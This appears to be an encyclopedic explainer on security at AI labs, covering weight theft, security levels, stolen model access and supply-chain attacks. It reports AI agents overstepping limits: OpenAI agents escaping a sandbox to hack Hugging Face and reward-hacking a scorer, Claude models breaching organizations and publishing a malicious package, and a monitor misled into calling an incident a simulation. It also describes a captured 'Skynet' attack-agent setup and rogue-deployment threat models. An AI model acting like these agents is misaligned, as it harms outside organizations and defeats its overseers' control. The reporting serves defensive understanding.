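# Security breaches at AI labs and model platforms, and the fear that AI tools could run amok

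## How AI models are built and where security can fail

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by running a training program over enormous amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company's development infrastructure consists of the computers, code, data, accounts and services from other firms that it uses to build, test, store and distribute its models. Security at AI labs means keeping people, and lately the models too, from taking, changing or disabling parts of that infrastructure, or from using it to reach someone else's.

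Much of the security work at an AI lab is ordinary computer security, such as protecting passwords and customer records. But a thief who copies a model can run it without its maker's rules, and someone who tampers with a model can make it misbehave months later. A model can also break into computer systems itself. Companies now connect models to tools such as a command line or a browser so that the models can carry out many steps on their own. A model set up this way is called an agent.

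Until 2026, mostly specialists discussed the subject. On 16 July of that year Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test. An Associated Press story carried by WTOP compared the episode to science fiction. It quoted Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, calling the hack a warning shot, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, saying that investors hear OpenAI's stories of danger as stories of power. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* noted that their draft predated the disclosure. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledged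 that Claude models had broken into three organizations. That also made national news, including PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

### From raw data to a released model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the company has published an outline of its training data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own web crawler. More came from partner companies, hired professionals and, depending on their privacy settings, users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Earlier GPT models also wrote synthetic examples for Astra to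 learn from.

Programs then filter all this and remove duplicates. The whole chain from crawler to finished training set is called the data pipeline. Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so labs have to trust the filters for much of their security here. An attacker trying to plant material in the training data, a technique called data poisoning, may not need to break into the lab if the crawler will pick up a web page containing that material. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, judged this stage particularly vulnerable because it relies so heavily on outside data and tools and on human labellers.

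Training turns the data into weights. It needs code, much of it free software that other people maintain, and a training cluster, which is many specialised chips working together. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra trained on more than 100,000 of these chips at the Stargate site in Texas. Later in training, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed. Many of those tasks involve tools, so a model can be running commands on the company's machines well before it is finished. Security problems can start at this stage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training had begun leaving one another unauthorized notes on an internal service in May, two months before the intrusion.

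The weights are then stored, with copies wherever the model has to run. Anyone who controls the weights effectively controls the model. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also paused some of its most advanced training, including Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the machines' security.

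Labs need a safe place for models to run code during training and tests, so they use a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to have no route, or only controlled routes, to other systems. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes one such setup. Each run got its own isolated environment with a command line, the programming language Python and, for some tasks, a browser. Agents often have to install software packages. To keep the sandboxes from fetching these from the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal package store, a commercial product called Artifactory, that fetched them instead. A web cache did a similar job for web pages. Many of the runs used the same credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) to reach the package store.

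The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents inside it could connect to the package store, which did. This was a sensible enough design, but in hindsight it clearly made the isolation depend on software that OpenAI had not written. That software contained zero-days, flaws its maker did not know about and so had not fixed.

Labs also use outside companies for testing, so their security can depend on how a contractor sets up a test, even when their own networks are well guarded. The firm Irregular built the exercises in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems, and Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. When OpenAI planned outside testing of Astra, it promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work.

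Staff also use new models before customers do, often as coding agents that read and edit the company's own software. These agents have access to the development infrastructure by design, so a sandbox offers little protection. OpenAI had monitors on most of this use before July.

The developer then releases the model. Customers of a closed model like Astra send requests to the company's servers and never receive the weights. OpenAI also staged the launch, at first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Developers of open models instead put the weights on a hub for anyone to download, and the downloaded file can itself be a security risk. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024, which exploited a file format that can carry program code along with the weights. People were still finding such models there a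 year later.

The software that people use to run downloaded models also has security problems. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent* that much of it is too new to appear in the databases that security scanners rely on, and that its irregular version numbers cause errors in tools that check whether a program is out of date. Individuals and small teams with little security training often expose it directly to the internet.

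### Why labs test models with the safeguards off

A released model comes with safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, training that makes it refuse them, and monitoring of what it does. The filters and monitoring can be separated from the model's weights. For example, Anthropic released the same model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with extra blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant blocks, for a few trusted partners.

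Before release, a lab wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past those layers. If a filter interrupts a hacking exercise, the testers learn that the filter works but little about the model, and if the model refuses, they can't tell whether it is unwilling or unable. The lab would then have to choose safeguards for the release without knowing what abilities they need to contain. So labs switch the filters off, which Anthropic describes as standard for cybersecurity tests. They sometimes also test a "helpful-only" version without safety training, though the Claude models in the 2026 incidents still had their safety training.

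Anthropic said the practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." With the safeguards off, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox, and in 2026 the sandbox failed at both companies. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. Critics had a fair point when they said in July that nobody should be astonished, since people had chosen to turn the safeguards off.

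Still, the case for switching safeguards off doesn't justify leaving off everything that OpenAI did. A filter that blocks the model's answers distorts the measurement, but a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and alerts a human doesn't affect it until the human steps in. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. In a follow-up test, it kept its safeguards in observation-only mode. It seems OpenAI should have done this from the start, although monitors can fail too. When Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's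 reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole incident as a simulation.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) defines an AI security issue as any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines these properties. Including accidents is useful here because a misconfigured test can do as much damage as an intruder.

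Secrecy means that only authorized people can read or copy something. In the July intrusion, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test material from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Such leaks matter because later models can train on the test questions, after which a high score no longer means much. A leak of model weights would be far more serious, because nobody can take back the copies.

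A system has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. Ultralytics makes widely used image-recognition software, and attackers published altered versions of its package that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Developers noticed the mining and reported it. They might well miss a backdoor in a model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the model works normally the rest of the time.

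Availability means that a system works when people need it. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's package store went down because the company's own agents overloaded it. As far as anyone has reported, no agent was trying to cause an outage.

### Who acted, and what they reached

Most incidents can be classified by who acts and what they reach. An outsider, an insider or the model itself can reach data, weights, the training process, the test environment or other people's systems.

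In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, and some machines installed the fake, which collected usernames and private files. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software, data or services they already trust.

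| Incident | Who acted | What they reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake torchtriton package, 2022 | Outsiders | The training process, through developers' tools | Smith and Ingram |
| Altered Ultralytics package | Outsiders | Other people's systems | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Package-store outage at OpenAI, July 2026 | The model itself | The test environment | OpenAI |
| Copying of private test material, July 2026 | The model itself | Data | OpenAI |
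| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The model itself | Other people's systems | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI, 2026 | The model itself | Other people's systems | Anthropic |

None of the incidents in the table was the work of an insider, but insiders are still a risk because an employee already holds the credentials that an outsider has to steal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the European code of practice for the most advanced models requires their providers to address insider risks. The table also has no thefts of model weights, which the next section covers.

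These categories overlap. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test environment and ended in another company's servers. Mythos 5, much like the torchtriton attackers, uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The effect on those systems was the same as if a criminal had uploaded it, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it without having to identify the uploader. But when the attacker is a model, there is a company that could have stopped the attack at the source. "Who acted" also does not mean "who is to blame". Mythos 5 published the package, but people had told it that it had no internet access and then left the connection open.

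### What "running amok" can mean

People use "run amok" for at least three situations. The first is the unrestricted use of a stolen or altered model. The model may do exactly what its new operator wants, and the danger comes from that person, who has escaped the maker's limits. The second is overreach, where an agent goes beyond what its task allows, usually to finish the task. The third is loss of control, where a system keeps acting after its operators can no longer direct or stop it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR studies an early form of this called "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

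The AI models involved in the 2026 incidents overreached. After a review, Anthropic described its models' behaviour as reckless, but found that they never left their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's agents went much further, with hundreds of them working together on an attack. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

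Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts their unauthorized acquisition of resources among the warning signs of a loss of control. The dates partly support these accounts, because a company cannot usefully control a system without knowing what the system is doing. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

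But OpenAI had started those runs, and once its staff understood what was happening, they could begin stopping them and lock away the weights. It seems to me right to draw the line at losing the ability to shut agents down, which makes July a severe case of overreach that went unwatched for far too long. It is unclear how long developers will keep that ability. In the spring, METR assessed that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to remove them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

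## Stolen model weights and stolen access

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working system, and the company that made it has no way to disable the copy. Stolen customer records, by contrast, lose much of their value within months because customers can change their passwords and cancel their bank cards.

### What a thief can do with the weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights file, suitable computers with enough computing power, and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The architecture is the layout of the calculations that use the weights. Labs find it hard to keep secret because so many of their engineers need to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

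A stolen copy of a model runs without the maker's filters and monitoring, because those run on the maker's own servers. The maker can't see what the thief asks for or cut off access. The model may still refuse some requests, because its safety training is in the weights. But the thief can train it further, which takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Researchers have repeatedly shown with open-weight models that a little extra training can remove most refusals. Extra training can also make the model better at a particular task, such as writing malicious software.

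The theft also can't be undone. The maker can lock away its own copy of the model, as OpenAI did with its research model after the July intrusion, but it can't lock away the thief's copy.

Stealing a model's weights also saves the thief the high cost of training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 100 million novels. Those figures are from 2024, and the Greek news outlet Protothema now puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions of dollars.

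Still, the thief lacks much of what the maker has. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs a terabyte of chip memory just to load. That barely fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so a criminal group could probably rent enough hardware to run a copy. Running thousands of agents at once takes something closer to a data centre. The weights also come without the software that turns a model into a useful agent, and without the engineers who know how to run it efficiently. The maker also keeps improving its models, while the stolen one stays the same unless the thief can improve it.

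### Why the size of the file helps the defenders

The weights of a leading model are an enormous file that takes far longer to copy than a password, which gives defenders an advantage. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters) at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the company caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days, or roughly two years and nine months.

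The cap gives the company time to notice a theft. After its agents reached the internet in July, OpenAI took twelve days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to them. In that time, a thief with the uncapped line could copy the whole model about 130 times. Under the cap, the thief would have 12 gigabytes, or 1.2% of the file, which is practically useless. These amounts are the same whether a person or an agent sends the data.

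In May 2025, Anthropic described limits on data leaving its network. Its systems look for unusual amounts of outgoing data and can block the traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to take the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. It also said that setting the limits had a side benefit, because staff had to find out where data was leaving its internal systems.

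The example simplifies real networks. If the thief can compress the weights to half a byte each, the 1,000 days become 500. If the cap applies separately to each of 100 machines and the thief controls all of them, the theft takes ten days. A popular service also can't keep its total traffic close to a gigabyte a day. If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text in a day, the company sends out a terabyte, the size of the entire model.

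The company therefore has to separate the route that carries answers to customers from any route by which someone could read the weights. RAND considers this feasible. Staff and programs use the weights constantly but rarely need unrestricted access to the whole file, so the company can give them interfaces that resist copying.

None of this stops someone from walking out with a storage drive. To prevent that, the company has to limit who can get near the weights and how many copies exist. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some labs still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

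### Which attackers the labs can stop

RAND's report also introduced the five-level scale that companies and officials now use to discuss how well a lab protects its weights. Each level is a set of measures against one class of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
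| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The measures range from ordinary off-the-shelf products at level 1 to advanced network isolation at level 5. Attackers' abilities also vary widely. When RAND (2024) announced the study, it gave the example of someone trying to find and exploit a flaw in a lab's machine learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the best-resourced states more than 80%. These rough figures are rounded averages of expert opinion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a more recent attempt to specify the requirements for level 5, describes the attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything public.

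On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level 3. Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to its story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

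Neither company disputed the rating in the replies news outlets carried. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment, and said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that needed government help. Its spokesperson also told the Israeli news site Ynet that it had moved dozens of employees to security work, tightened the rules for its development computers and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

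Most press accounts slightly overstated the labs' security by taking the rating to mean that they are safe from criminals but exposed to states. Level 3 is also supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated ones. A lab just below Level 3 may have as much to fear from a bribed employee as from a foreign intelligence service.

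The rating also suggests that security has improved more slowly than the models. In its 2025 report on its stricter protections, Anthropic said it had designed them to protect its weights from attackers other than states. The measures included traffic limits, control over which software staff computers could run, and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. By late 2026 the company's security was still roughly at that standard, though its models were far more capable.

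Higher security levels are expensive. Rosen said the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive material, all of which slows work on adjusting and improving a model. Full isolation is especially difficult for a company whose customers expect the model to be online all day. RAND's top level included some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024.

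Anthropic has a point about government help, because a company knows less than a spy agency does about what other spy agencies can do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing firm from Anthropic's incidents. Irregular could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations, but it's hard to see how it would profit from this one.

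But labs can do much of the work without government help. In 2024, RAND listed measures that labs could put in place within a year, including keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people with access and running programs against insider threats. It also recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is using them. None of these was common at the time. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in December 2026 that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more." This seems reasonable, given that they have had two and a half years since RAND's list.

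### How far three researchers got inside OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely check a lab's security, but a test in July 2026 gives some idea of it. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers in India, from a small firm called Hacktron AI, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* describes the break-in as an authorized assessment that took about 72 hours. OpenAI runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, and it paid the team $6,500.

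The researchers started with OpenAI's discussion forum, which ran on another company's software. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them get into employees' accounts, and from there into a private code repository. As proof, they submitted a harmless proposed change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, this happened on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The researchers said they stopped as soon as they had proved their access and did not download or study the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of being notified.

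The researchers chose the targets and carried out most of the steps of the attack by hand. They used a version of Claude with some restrictions relaxed for approved security work, and its main contribution was a difficult piece of attack code. They failed with Claude Opus 4.8, then succeeded with the newer Opus 5, so a single model release seems to have put this attack within reach of a three-person team.

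The test is weak evidence of OpenAI's RAND level, because the levels concern weights and the researchers never reached any. But the code matters too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of know-how, the techniques that make a lab's models better than others. RAND identified 44 ways to steal it, compared with 38 for weights. A lab can keep its weights in a few places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

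Traffic limits do little to protect know-how, since a good idea takes up very little data. RAND set out five levels for protecting know-how, matched to the same five classes of attacker. A spy with Hacktron's access might have found some of what a thief of weights lacks, such as methods for improving the model after the theft.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's weights. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about thirty governments, reported no known cases as of December 2025. Ynet noted that even the Financial Times story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

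RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after Meta had begun sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither case seems to have involved a break-in. In each, the company had given copies to outsiders, and someone passed one on.

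The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab may never notice the theft, and an intelligence service that took them would have good reason to keep quiet. A lab that can't keep out the best state hackers may also be unable to detect them.

### Why steal a model when good ones are free?

Anyone can legally download an open-weight model, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed models. At the end of July 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, showed that open models could match the leading closed ones. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI's announcement, believed that even an open model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape a similar sandbox and break into most networks. If this is right,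 someone who steals a leading model gains a few months over someone who waits for the next free one.

This argument is quite strong when applied to criminals. A gang that wants an unmonitored hacking assistant can already have one for the price of the hardware, without breaking into a well-guarded company. Ptacek was giving his opinion and had not run an experiment, but he was surely right that OpenAI's weak sandbox contributed as much to what happened in July as its strong models did.

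The argument is weaker for states. A few months' lead can matter a lot in computer security, where an attacker with a better model may find flaws before the defenders do. A spy agency could also return every few months to steal the newest version and keep its lead. Comparisons between open and closed models cover only released models, and a thief inside a lab might find a better one that hasn't been released.

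On 2 December 2026, two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The agency also warned that an adversary who obtained the discoveries, through theft or its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. No open-weight model is known to offer anything comparable, and a thief who stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat it.

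The attackers with the most to gain from stolen weights are largely the ones that a lab at level 3 can't stop. How much they gain depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of freely available ones. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it, and the same would be nearly true of a closed model if an equally capable one were freely available.

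### Using a model without stealing it

Many people who misuse someone else's model steal access to it rather than its weights. They find a model server that its owner left open to the internet, or they steal a key to a paid service. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. The total therefore shows how many attackers are looking but is little evidence of how often they succeed.

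One of the visitors sent the decoy a complete set of instructions for an attack agent. A model that followed them would look for vulnerable computers, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It would have about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators called one of its modes "Skynet", after the machine network in the *Terminator* films. Since the decoy never carried out the instructions, Symantec could not learn how well the agent worked. Its researchers said that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent lowered the skill an attacker needs.

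Other decoys have attracted similar visitors. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found that question in his honeypot's records. It is a quick way to check whether a model is responding, and he concluded that the senders mostly wanted free use of one. Techzine reported on an earlier campaign of tens of thousands of attacks, in which attempts began within hours of a server appearing in internet-wide scans. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's own network of decoys and found attackers using hijacked models to run agents against real organizations. This makes it less likely that the instructions Symantec captured were an isolated case.

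Stolen access, unlike stolen weights, lets criminals use computing power that the victim pays for. The attackers also stay anonymous, because any trail leads first to the victim's server or account. With a stolen key to a commercial model, they still have to get past the maker's safeguards, and they usually can't retrain the model as they like. An exposed server running an open-weight model may have no filters or monitoring, so while their access lasts, the attackers have much of the freedom that stolen weights would give them.

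The owner can usually end stolen access by canceling the key or closing the server, whereas a lab can't shut off a stolen copy of its model. The attackers can then look for another victim, and Symantec advised anyone who sets up an AI service to assume that attackers will find it soon. Preventing stolen access also costs far less than the measures at the upper end of RAND's scale, and for many of the exposed servers, requiring a password would be enough.

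## Attacks through packages, model hubs and coding assistants

A password keeps strangers out of a model server, but it doesn't stop a supply-chain attack, in which the victim unknowingly installs malicious software, often through a routine update.

### Why AI development is exposed

Installing one free software package often brings in dozens more, because each package depends on others and the installer fetches them automatically. Unless developers specify an exact version, which is called pinning, the installer generally takes the newest one. A malicious version of a popular package can therefore reach many companies within an hour, before anyone there has looked at it.

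All software has this problem, but it is especially serious in AI software. Much of that software is only a few years old, and small teams maintain programs that very large companies use. AI software also tends to have access to valuable credentials. A program that connects a product to several companies' models needs a key for each company, and an agent may need access to email, databases and code as well.

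Many of those credentials leak. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by the security company GitGuardian, counted 28.65 million new credentials that developers had left in public code on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Eight of the ten fastest-growing kinds were for AI services. Developers who wrote code with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked credentials at twice the usual rate. GitGuardian sells software for finding such leaks, and some of the growth must come from more people using AI services. That wouldn't explain Claude Code's doubled rate, which might have something to do with who uses the tool.

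Model files can be dangerous too. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2024 exploited pickle, a Python format that developers commonly used for years to save models. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer may run when it opens the file. A newer format called safetensors stores only the model's numbers and some labels. This solves part of the problem, but some models and datasets also come with small loading programs, which can do anything other programs can. A flaw in how Hugging Face handled datasets contributed to the July 2026 intrusion.

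### The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

In May 2026 someone copied the Hugging Face page of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, and published it under the account name Open-OSS. The description matched the original almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's own document. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository (the project's folder of files) and run one of the files.

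According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the file printed fake training output so that it seemed to be loading a model. On Windows, it also quietly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. By then the repository had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

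The 244,000 downloads don't equate to 244,000 victims, because a download counter records requests for files, and one script can make thousands of requests. The total averages nearly four downloads a second for a page that had existed for barely a day. HiddenLayer judged the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the likes are good evidence for this. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The other ten may have belonged to real people. The evidence that the downloads were inflated is less direct, but it would be odd to fake the likes and not the downloads.

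Even a genuine download did no harm until the user ran the file, and on a Mac or Linux computer the attack failed without any visible sign. HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of infected computers, which could be a handful or many thousands. The inflated download count was probably meant to make the repository look popular. Anyone browsing the trending list that day would have seen what looked like a widely downloaded OpenAI model.

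The safer file format would not have helped, because the malicious code was in a separate program that victims ran themselves, following the instructions. The code on the page also fetched its commands from another website, so the attackers could change the attack without touching the repository. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical code, uploaded from a different account two weeks earlier, on 24 April. Their names resembled those of popular models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

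### From an AI office assistant into Vercel

Companies also expose themselves through outside services their employees sign up for. In June 2025, Context.ai, a small AI company, launched an office assistant whose agents could make presentations and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications. To let the agents act in those applications, users had to grant the assistant access to their accounts. Context.ai then held access tokens, which let a program into an account without the password.

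According to Trend Micro, password-stealing malware infected Context.ai around February 2026. In March the company discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, told one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably copied some users' tokens and used one to enter the Google workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Context.ai said in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when the assistant asked for permissions.

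According to Vercel's own bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, which are settings where applications commonly keep keys and database passwords. The attacker read the ones that Vercel classed as "non-sensitive", which meant only that customers had not switched on the feature that stops anyone reading the values back. Vercel told customers to treat any keys and passwords among these settings as exposed and to replace them.

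Vercel said that the attack affected a limited subset of customers, and it later found a few more affected accounts. It also checked its packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and found no tampering. Many websites use these packages, so a malicious version could have spread the attack far beyond Vercel's own customers. A seller on a criminal forum asked $2 million for the stolen data, according to Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth hoarding problem*.

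Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai pointed out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings seemed to have let one employee grant broad access to a company workspace. Both points are fair. A third failure was that nobody cancelled the tokens in March. Shutting down Context.ai's servers did not disable the copies the intruder already had, because the tokens gave access to accounts at Google.

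### LiteLLM and the training data supplier

LiteLLM is a free package that lets an application use models from many companies through a single connection. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. These versions searched a victim's computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to the attackers.

The attack had started with Trivy, a free security scanner that developers use to look for known flaws in their software. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* traces the attack back to late February, when an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow and stole a powerful credential from the Trivy project. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to release a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on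 their own code before each release, and the compromised version gave the attackers the means to publish in the developers' name.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three causes of the compromise in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of preparing a release ran in one shared environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing the package, which any step could read. Nobody had pinned the version of Trivy, so the release system picked up the malicious one.

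The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). An alert from NHS Digital, which handles technology for England's health service, puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. The package has millions of downloads a day. Even at one million, spread evenly, 40 minutes would bring about 28,000 downloads and three hours about 125,000. Many of those would have been older, pinned versions, and people using LiteLLM's official ready-made server image escaped because it used one. But some victims had never chosen LiteLLM and got it because another AI package depended on it. As a precaution, LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed the package before 16:00 without pinning a version.

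One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages.

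Mercor's official statements are milder, but they don't rule out a serious breach. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told affected experts that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but the letter dates the access to 24 to 30 March. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about nine hours, so the gang's claim is at least physically possible. The letter also describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

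When its investigation ended in June, Mercor (2026) said that the intruder had reached sensitive information on "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. That subset could still include many people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people, which would be under 1% of the total.

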